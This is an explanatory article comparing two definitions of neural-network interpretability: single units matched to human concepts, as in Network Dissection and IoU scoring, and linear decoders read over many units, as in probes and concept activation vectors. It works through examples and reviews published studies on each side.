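# Defining the interpretability of neural units: single-unit alignment with a concept or a decoder over many units

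## Units, concepts and decoders

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic automatically, so nobody specifies what the intermediate results represent. Interpretability research tries to work this out afterwards. Much of it studies where concepts appear in a network. Concepts are properties that people can name or recognise, such as "contains a dog" or "is in German".

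Researchers disagree about what counts as finding a human concept in a neural network. A network is interpretable under the unit-level definition to the extent that its single units each match a human concept. It is interpretable under the population-level definition to the extent that a simple trained function, called a decoder, can read human concepts from many units together. The same information can be interpretable under one definition but not the other, as an example with two units can show.

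### From a unit to a layer

A unit is one scalar output inside a network, usually a neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron in the next layer has the corresponding weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The neuron then applies the nonlinearity ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its activation on that input is 0.666. Two neighbouring neurons with different weights have activations of 1.57 and 0, the latter because its sum is about −3.

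The layer's response to the input is then a list of numbers, the vector h = (0.67, 1.57, 0). This vector is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. In a convolutional network, the usual image classifier of the 2010s, a small set of weights slides across the image and produces a map of activations. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the map a channel and each position in it a neuron. Work on interpreting image classifiers, however, mostly treats the whole channel as one unit.

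A direction is a weighted sum of the units in a layer, w·h = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ. Geometrically, it is a line through the space, and the sum gives the point's position along that line. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A basis is a full set of axes for describing the points. The neuron basis has one axis for each neuron, but other sets of axes describe the same points equally well.

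The meaning of "unit" also varies. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit, including directions. The dispute is easier to state if "unit" means a neuron or a channel, and a direction is a combination of several units.

### Two ways to keep score

Both definitions start from a set of example inputs and a label c(x) for each, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. Write a unit's activations on all the examples as one vector, aₖ, and the labels as another, c. Oikarinen and colleagues went through evaluation methods from 19 studies, very different on the surface, and found that nearly all of them reduce to some score s(aₖ, c) computed from those two vectors. The unit-level score of a layer for concept c is the best value that any single unit reaches:

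U(c) = maxₖ s(aₖ, c)

The result depends heavily on the choice of s. One common choice is the correlation between the two vectors, which is 1 when they rise and fall in proportion. Another is intersection over union (IoU). To compute it, one sets a threshold above which the unit counts as active, then divides the number of examples where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true.

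Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only on the pets. Recall, which they define as the share of the unit's active pictures that show the concept, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, which they define as the share of the concept's pictures on which the unit is active, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 only for "pet"; it is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". They tested 18 measures for bias towards labels that are too broad or too narrow, and only five passed, including correlation and IoU.

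The population-level score comes from a linear decoder, which computes w·h(x) + b and predicts "present" when the result is above zero:

P(c) = share of held-out examples on which the prediction agrees with c(x)

Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on some of the examples and measure held-out accuracy on the others, because a decoder with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise the labels. Accuracy also needs a baseline. Guessing gets 50% for a concept present in half the examples, and a decoder that always answers "absent" gets high accuracy for a rare concept.

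The two scores are more closely related than the dispute suggests. Feucht and Bau describe k-sparse probes, which are decoders that can read from only k neurons. With k = 1 the probe reads a single neuron, and with k equal to the size of the layer it is an ordinary linear decoder. Since an ordinary decoder can put all its weight on one unit, it should do at least as well as the best one-neuron probe, apart from errors in fitting. The population-level definition is therefore easier to satisfy, and the important question is how much the two scores can differ.

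### Two units, rotated

Let A and B be independent concepts, each present in half of all inputs. Let a layer have two units, one equal to A and the other equal to B. Both concepts have a perfect score under either definition. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new units are

u₁ = (A + B)/√2 and u₂ = (B − A)/√2

Four kinds of input are possible, all equally common:

| A | B | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
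| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A and B each have variance 1/4, and their covariance is zero because they are independent. The covariance of u₁ with A is therefore 1/(4√2), and the variance of u₁ is also 1/4, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For u₂, the correlation with A is about −0.71. No threshold on either unit alone identifies A in more than three of the four cases, and the highest IoU between u₁ and A is about 0.67.

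Now subtract the two:

(u₁ − u₂)/√2 = [(A + B) − (B − A)]/2 = A

A decoder with weights 0.71 and −0.71 and an offset of −0.5 is right every time, so the population-level score for A is still 100%. The unit-level score, measured by correlation, has dropped from 1 to 0.71. The same holds for B, which equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2.

A neuron's "tuning" is the way its response depends on the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe each neuron's tuning as the projection of the population's responses onto one axis. Rotating the whole cloud of responses gives every neuron a new tuning, a mixture of the old ones, but preserves all distances between responses. It also preserves what a linear decoder can read out, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction. One therefore cannot tell from the distances alone whether a few selective neurons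 carry a distinction or many neurons share it.

The next layer of a network can also absorb a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows this for two layers of weights. If O is a rotation, then W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x, so the output is the same whichever axes the middle layer has. This identity assumes no nonlinearity between the layers. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neuron axes differently from all others. This is the usual reason for expecting a privileged basis, one whose individual axes are meaningful.

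The rotated units are also meaningful. u₁ is above zero exactly when A or B is present, so it would have an IoU of 1 if the list of concepts included "A or B". A unit-level score always depends on which concepts people chose to label. The example is also an easy case because it has as many units as concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, so no choice of axes could give every feature its own axis.

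### Present, separate, used

The word "interpretable" conflates three questions: whether a concept is present in a layer's activity, whether it has its own unit, and whether the network uses it to produce its output.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, distinguishes information that a state carries from information in a usable format. The signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the brain can work it out, but a linear decoder cannot extract it without further processing. Success with a linear decoder therefore shows more than that the information is present. Baker and colleagues note that linear decoding may be too strict a test of usability, because single biological neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lax, because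 real neurons have sparse connections and may not be able to use a rotated code equally well.

Requiring a concept to have its own unit is stricter than requiring that a decoder can read it from many units. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, often fail the stricter condition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives them as a main reason for treating directions rather than neurons as the functional parts of a network.

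Whether a network uses a concept is a causal question that decoding accuracy cannot settle, as Baker and colleagues stress. Suppose the layer after the rotated pair computes only (u₁ + u₂)/√2, which equals B. A decoder can still recover A perfectly from the pair, yet A has no effect on later layers. The same could happen in the original layer, where A has its own unit, if the next layer gave that unit a weight of zero.

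Some philosophers define representation partly by use. Harding's 2023 account, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), holds that a pattern of activations represents a feature only if the system uses the information to perform its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same criterion and adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent, for instance by taking their "dog" value when there is no dog. These criteria don't require a dedicated neuron. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a trained network often matches a simple high-level algorithm only after one transforms its activity, for example by a rotation, and the parts that carry the algorithm's variables are generally not individual neurons.

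### Concept cells, population codes and the 2013 claim

The disagreement is older than deep learning. Neuroscientists long worked from the "neuron doctrine". *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes this as the view that single neurons are the functional units of the nervous system and that each is activated by a specific feature of the world. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the extreme version to the 1960s, when Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother and Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells for categories of objects.

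Electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients later recorded something close to this. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Cells of this type, known as concept cells, also responded to a person's written or spoken name. But they do not match concepts one to one, since some responded to both Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Rey and colleagues cite estimates that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 people or objects, and that up to a million neurons respond to each concept. They treat these figures as upper bounds because the pictures showed things that mattered to the patient, and a session with about 100 pictures will miss any cell that responds to something rarer.

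Research on movement supported the population view, in which information is read from many neurons together. Each neuron in the motor cortex is tuned to a direction of arm movement, and computing where a monkey is about to reach requires pooling many of them. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* uses this as its example of population coding. In *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, Ebitz and Hayden see the population view "drawing level" with the older single-neuron doctrine. There is also evidence for it in the hippocampus, where concept cells are found. Using a decoding model and 721 neurons from the human hippocampus, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* found five visual categories spread across groups of neurons. Those categories were broad, whereas concept cells respond to particular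 people and places, so both findings can be right.

The argument came to artificial networks in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. Earlier researchers had judged a unit by the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, these are the images that maximise φ(x)·eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v. They tried this on networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the image classifier AlexNet, using images held out from training. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as those for a single unit did. They also drew on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent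 words. A rotated set of word vectors works as well as the original, so the individual coordinates are unlikely to carry meaning.

The evidence for so broad a claim was thin. Szegedy and colleagues displayed example images but did not count how many units or directions looked meaningful. Top images are also a lenient test. Oikarinen and colleagues show that having people judge a unit by its top images amounts to measuring recall alone, the score that could not be used to separate "pet" from "animal". The top images of the rotated unit u₁ all contain both A and B, so anyone would find them coherent, and the unit's recall for A is 1, the same as the original unit's.

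Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) still took the claim that the axes are arbitrary as the default hypothesis to test in *Network Dissection*. If it were true, two networks trained from different starting weights might learn the same space, but their axes within it would be expected to match only by chance. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks with a measure that is sensitive to rotation and found that their axes aligned at above-chance levels across diverse architectures and training sets. Training therefore seems to favour some axes, though two networks can share an axis that matches no concept a person could name.

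## The case for defining interpretability by the single unit

To test whether a network's own axes are special, Bau and colleagues needed to quantify how interpretable a layer is. They started from the idea of a disentangled representation, in which each variable corresponds to one meaningful factor of the problem, for instance one unit for lamps and another for stairways. Because whether two ideas count as mixed up depends on human perception, they defined interpretability by how well single units align with concepts people recognize.

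Ideally, every unit would match exactly one concept. Bau and colleagues did not expect hidden layers to achieve this, and they knew of earlier experiments in which a concept aligned with a combination of units. By design, a concept spread across several units adds nothing to their score, because they want to measure how well a layer separates concepts. They distinguish this from the layer's discriminative power, which is how well its activations support a task. Rotating a layer, for example, preserves its discriminative power but greatly reduces the number of units that match a concept.

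Trained networks can also rank differently on single-unit alignment and on how well a decoder performs over many units. Bau and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise human actions from the last convolutional layer of several networks. Layers with more object detectors tended to do better, but the best layer came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and it had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on photographs of places.

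The practical advantage of separated concepts is that a researcher can read a concept such as lamps directly from its own unit, without training a decoder. The measurement only requires running images through the network, so there are no fitted weights that could construct a concept from units that do not individually show it. On their project page, Bau and colleagues cautiously call the interpretable units found so far "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

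### Scoring a unit against 1,197 concepts

The method, Network Dissection, needs images labeled to show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing data sets into Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"), which has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
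| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels outline the concept pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and kept only concepts with at least ten images.

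A unit here is a convolutional channel, so its response to an image is a coarse map of activations. For each unit k, one collects the activations at every position in every Broden image and finds the threshold Tₖ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

The next step is to enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring points by weighted averaging. The locations where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ form the unit's mask, Mₖ(x). One then compares the mask with the region L_c(x) labelled as concept c and adds up over the images:

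IoU(k, c) = Σ|Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

This is the same intersection over union as before, with locations inside images in place of whole images.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 locations, a concept covers 20,000, and 2,000 locations belong to both. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000, so the IoU is 2,000/23,000, or about 0.087. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. This unit easily qualifies, although 60% of its mask lies outside the concept and it misses 90% of the concept's area. For a mask and concept of these sizes, an overlap of 962 locations would be enough.

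The cut-off is a convention. According to Bau and colleagues, changing it alters how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. When a unit passes for several concepts, they keep only the highest-scoring concept. A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts its units match, called the number of unique detectors, so ten units that detect dogs add one.

### What a score of 0.04 can mean

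Because the mask has a fixed size, some concepts can hardly pass. The overlap is at most as large as the smaller of the two regions, and the union is at least as large as the bigger one, so

IoU ≤ min(|M|, |L|) / max(|M|, |L|)

If a unit's mask covers 5,000 of a million locations (0.5%) and a concept covers 200,000, their IoU cannot exceed 5,000/200,000 = 0.025. This is below the 0.04 threshold, so the unit would not count as a detector for the concept even if it responded strongly to that concept and nothing else. Only concepts that cover between 200 and 125,000 locations, or 0.02% to 12.5% of the total, can exceed the threshold.

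One rule relaxes this limit for some categories. Many images lack certain kinds of label, so Bau and colleagues compute each score only on images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Otherwise a stripe detector would lose points for responding to a striped shirt in an image without texture labels. Suppose the images with texture labels contain 100,000 of the million locations, and 3,000 of the unit's 5,000 active locations fall within them. A texture could then cover up to three quarters of the labelled area and still pass. The rule doesn't help colours, because every pixel in Broden has a colour label. A colour that covers a fifth of all pixels can still score at most about 0.025.

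Even good detectors have modest scores. The examples Bau and colleagues chose for their project page range from 0.058 to 0.293, with the highest score going to a train detector in a ResNet. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method. It kept the 4% cut-off but raised the threshold share from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the area a common concept can cover, and replaced the fixed annotations with a segmentation model that marks 1,825 concepts automatically. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on scenes, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

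One of those units responds to airplanes. The network learned to detect them without an airplane label, though its training labels include "hangar" and "runway." The unit's IoU is only 9%. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used it as a classifier on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, by checking whether its highest activation in an image passed a fixed value. This separated the two airplane classes from the other object classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else.

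The unit clearly carries information about airplanes, but the 85.6% figure overstates how selective it is. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit is right 85.6% of the time on both groups and all classes are equally large, it activates correctly on 0.17% of all images and wrongly on 14.4%. Only about one in 85 of the images that activate it would show an airplane. A higher threshold would improve that ratio but miss more airplanes.

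### Whether people accept the labels

IoU is useful only if the resulting labels make sense to people. Bau and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers about units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The workers saw 15 images, with the patches where a unit was most active highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the unit's top images.

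In the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took the human phrases from an earlier study in which three people described each unit. They kept the most common description, or the most confident one when the three disagreed. Other workers then checked whether that description was valid. Only units that passed counted as interpretable and entered the comparison, in which workers did not know which phrases came from the algorithm.

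| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best in conv5, the last convolutional layer, where workers accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of the human labels. The gap varied by type of concept. Workers accepted slightly more of the automatic labels than the human ones for conv5 units that detect scenes (86% against 81%), but far fewer for textures (39% against 96%), though each of these groups has only about 20 units. Some of the differences arose because people and the algorithm described the same unit in different ways. For example, people labelled one conv4 unit as windows, while the algorithm labelled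 it as a chequered texture.

The 71% applies only to units that people had already found interpretable. If the other 62 units in conv5 count as failures, the share with an acceptable automatic label drops to about 54%. The test is also lenient for both columns, because the workers saw only images that activated the unit strongly. Their verdicts therefore approximate recall, and the workers could not detect a label that was too general. The experiment shows that most labels fit what a unit responds to most strongly, but it does not show whether the unit responds to the concept wherever it appears.

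### Explaining a single prediction with labelled units

Labelled units also make it possible to explain individual decisions. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations of a ResNet-152 to recognise what people in photographs were doing. Its score for an action is a sum with one term per unit:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here xₙ is unit n's activation, summed over its map, and wₙ is the weight the classifier learned for that unit. The units with the largest products wₙxₙ contributed most to the decision. Their labels name what they detect, and their enlarged activation maps show where in the image they detected it.

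For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units detected people, arms, plates and potted plants. For one classified as "fishing", they detected people, trees, rivers and water. The method can also suggest the source of an error. When the classifier mistook a gardening photograph for "cutting vegetables", one of the top units was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

The classifier is itself a decoder over many units, and single-unit labels make the terms in its sum readable, so the example shows how the two definitions can work together. But unlabeled units also contribute to the sum, and an explanation built from detectors leaves them out. Zhou and colleagues support the procedure with examples and do not measure how often such explanations are correct.

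### Concepts missing from the list

A unit can only receive a label that is in the data set. Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which Broden does not include. A unit can also be more specific than any available label. A detector for the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of the areas labelled "chair", so it might fall below the cut-off even though a person could describe it precisely. Zhou and colleagues also note that the enlarged maps can be a few pixels out of place, and that counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

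*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) shows how misleading a single label can be. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas searched for logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best formula with up to ten concepts had an IoU of 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts and excluded football fields. The unit detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single word that overlapped with it best.

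Across the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase is automatic, since a longer formula can always do at least as well as a shorter one. Mu and Andreas therefore also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged 69% meaningful and 31% polysemantic. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the concepts had something visual in common but no obvious connection in language. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The original method makes such a unit look uninterpretable or gives it a misleading name.

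The formulas also depend on the search. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best formulas at each length and extended only those. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the permitted formula with the highest IoU. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations from the older search were not the best available. The same unit can therefore get a lower score because the vocabulary is poor or the search is incomplete.

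A larger vocabulary also makes it clearer that interpretable units are not always associated with accurate predictions. Mu and Andreas found that the scene classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated its more interpretable units (r = 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (r = −0.60). That network's most interpretable units responded to superficial cues, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not the second.

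For language, researchers can draw the concepts from the training text. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) took the sentences that activated each unit most and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each fragment until it was as long as an average sentence, fed it to the network and kept the three fragments with the highest activation. One unit in a translation network matched "legal", "law" and "legislative". This method doesn't need a list of concepts written in advance, but it still takes its candidates from a unit's strongest examples, and it can't find a concept that no short stretch of text expresses.

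The formula for a unit's score can itself depend on the choice of vocabulary. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) measures how strongly a unit's activation is associated with a concept by their mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. It defines selectivity as that association divided by the sum of the unit's associations with all concepts in the vocabulary. A unit equally associated with every concept would have a selectivity of 1/24 (about 4%) on the paper's shortest list of medical diagnoses and 1/354 (about 0.3%) on its longest.

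Knauer and colleagues also examined how high a score could get by chance, which the 0.04 cut-off does not show. Network Dissection gives each unit the best-scoring of more than a thousand concepts, so even a meaningless unit has a best match. The researchers shuffled the labels many times and kept only the unit-concept pairs that beat the shuffled scores, after correcting for the number of comparisons. In TabPFN, a network for tabular data that they applied to emergency-department records, fewer than 1% of units were significantly associated with a specific diagnosis and selective for it. This low share may reflect the list of diagnoses as much as the network, which had learned to predict outcomes such as intensive care and hospitalisation.

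### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations to form the mask. Zhou and colleagues chose this strict threshold because it brings out specific concepts. They also tested thresholds that kept between 0.25% and 4% of activations. The strictest settings found fewer objects, and looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. Two units, labelled as detectors of paintings and horses at the usual threshold, both became detectors of "brown" when the threshold was loose enough. Each unit's two labels are both correct, but they describe different levels of activation.

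La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the rest of the activation range. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each group. Some units became steadily more specific as their activation increased, such as one that responded to streets at every level but in narrower contexts at higher levels. Another unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels.

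Weak activations often had no specific meaning. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, generic combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey" made up 93% of the labels for the lowest activation group, 37% for the second lowest, and close to zero for the top three. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label from untrained networks, so they treat it as the search's output for random activations. The strict threshold therefore correctly excludes the weakest activations, but it also excludes a middle range where units respond to particular things. In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions.

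Taking all five groups into account, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units polysemantic, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% using the strongest activations. The comparison is rough, because La Rosa and colleagues call their judgements subjective and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its five labels were related, while Mu and Andreas required only one coherent formula. Still, the result means that a unit with a convincing label for its top activations may respond to something unrelated at lower ones.

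The labels also do not always cover the top activations well. For the original single-concept labels, La Rosa and colleagues found that on average only 14% of a unit's strongly active area lay on the concept in its label. This average probably includes many units that fall below the 0.04 IoU cut-off, since the mean IoU was just 0.05. Even so, it is far lower than we would expect if each unit responded to a single concept, as a list of labels suggests.

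### Testing the scores themselves

Some of these problems come from the networks and others from the way researchers compare a unit with a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues isolated the comparison problems with two sanity checks. Both start from a concept that describes a unit correctly and then damage its labels. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the concept's positive labels, making the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, making the concept too broad. A reasonable measure should give the damaged concept a lower score in both cases.

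They scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001. A measure passed if its score fell for over 90% of the real units, taken from image and language networks, and over 90% of the simulated units, which matched a concept perfectly. The first two columns of figures below give the share of real units whose score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Performance on known units |
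|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

The measures that passed were correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

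Most failures involve rare concepts. If a simulated unit is active on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that contain its concept and half the labels are removed, the labels no longer match the unit's activity on 0.05% of inputs. Accuracy therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, less than the required drop. IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71, however rare the concept is. This matters in practice because many units are active on very few inputs.

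Several earlier results rely on measures that do not reliably detect missing labels. Na and colleagues used a rescaled version of mean activation difference, which is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it, to show that their units were selective. Removing half of the labels at random hardly changes the average over the remaining ones, so a high value cannot show that a label covers everything a unit responds to. The balanced accuracy reported for the airplane unit has the same weakness. It dropped for only 64% of units in the missing-labels test.

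Sampling can also make a good measure unreliable. Scoring a unit on every input takes a lot of compute, so researchers who study language models often use a sample in which half the inputs are the ones that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Correlation passes both tests on ordinary data but fails them on such a sample. With so many strong examples, it behaves like recall, which favors labels that are too broad.

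The last column of the table comes from a different experiment. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct concept they knew, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every unit against every candidate concept and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is guessing. Correlation scored highest, ahead of IoU. They attribute this to IoU's threshold, which discards information and cannot suit every unit equally well. Correlation uses the whole range of activations, so it avoids the restriction to the top 0.5% that La Rosa and colleagues criticised.

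This favors the unit-level definition, because matching single units to concepts does not depend on a thresholded IoU. However, correlation does not help with concepts missing from the vocabulary, and Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that hidden units may differ systematically from the final-layer units on which correlation did best.

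Human judgement remains the obvious check for hidden units, but Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that uses a measure which passes both tests. Recall takes little work to measure because people only have to look at a unit's strongest examples, whereas correlation or IoU also requires labels for inputs that barely activate the unit, most of which do not contain the concept. They suggest oversampling strongly activating inputs and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, which would limit the work without favouring concept labels that are too broad.

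## The case for defining it by a decoder over many units

Better scoring does not help when no single unit represents the concept. Suppose ten channels respond to trains, but each also responds to something else, such as buses, rails or windows. Each would have a low IoU for "train", so Network Dissection would find no train detector, even if the ten channels together distinguish trains from everything else. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their method.

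A unit-by-unit search could miss many concepts because a layer can have fewer units than there are concepts to find. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, looked for 682 outlined concepts in the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Even if every channel matched a different concept perfectly, 426 concepts would have no channel of their own. The network may not represent all of them, but finding out requires reading several channels at once. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) argues more generally that single neurons can express only a limited amount and may not map neatly onto concepts that people defined in advance.

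### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called their linear decoders "probes" and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in a network. If h is the vector of a layer's activations, a probe for several classes computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Each row of W has one weight per unit, so Wh + b gives every class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting the probe changes only W and b, not the network. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck at a local optimum worse than the best solution.

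A layer never contains more information about the class than the layer before it. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information. Yet probes generally do better on later layers. Alain and Bengio explain that the information is present early on, as it is in the signal leaving the retina, but a linear function can use it only after further processing.

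They tested this on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The share of images that the probe misclassified fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Part of that fall may have a trivial cause. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the image, which leaves three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end, and a probe with more numbers to read has an advantage. But the error also fell among blocks with equally many channels:

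| Channels | Probe error, first block | Probe error, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

These probes predicted the classes the network had learned to predict, and critics object that a decoder's success on such labels is guaranteed in advance. Probes can also succeed on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% along the layers of a small handwritten-digit network with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy achieved on an untrained network, as well as with guessing. But probes can also use labels other than the network's own classes, so they can test whether a layer contains usable information about any property for which a researcher can supply examples.

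### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such decoders to study how a concept affects a prediction. To study stripes, for example, a user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

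The next step is to move an image's activations slightly in that direction and see whether the score for a class, say "zebra", goes up. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, and g is the zebra score as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for classifying zebras, and red for classifying fire engines, in two widely used image classifiers.

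The two rotated units from earlier show what the derivative adds to the decoder. The vector for concept A is (0.71, −0.71). If the next layer computes only B, its gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity to A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though a decoder reads A perfectly. In practice the fitted vector would be slightly off in one direction or the other, depending on the examples, so one fit would give a TCAV score of 1 and another a score of 0.

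Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues don't rely on a single fit. They typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This filters out vectors without a stable effect on the class, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is, because the score counts only signs. A concept that slightly raises the network's zebra output on every picture gets a score of 1.

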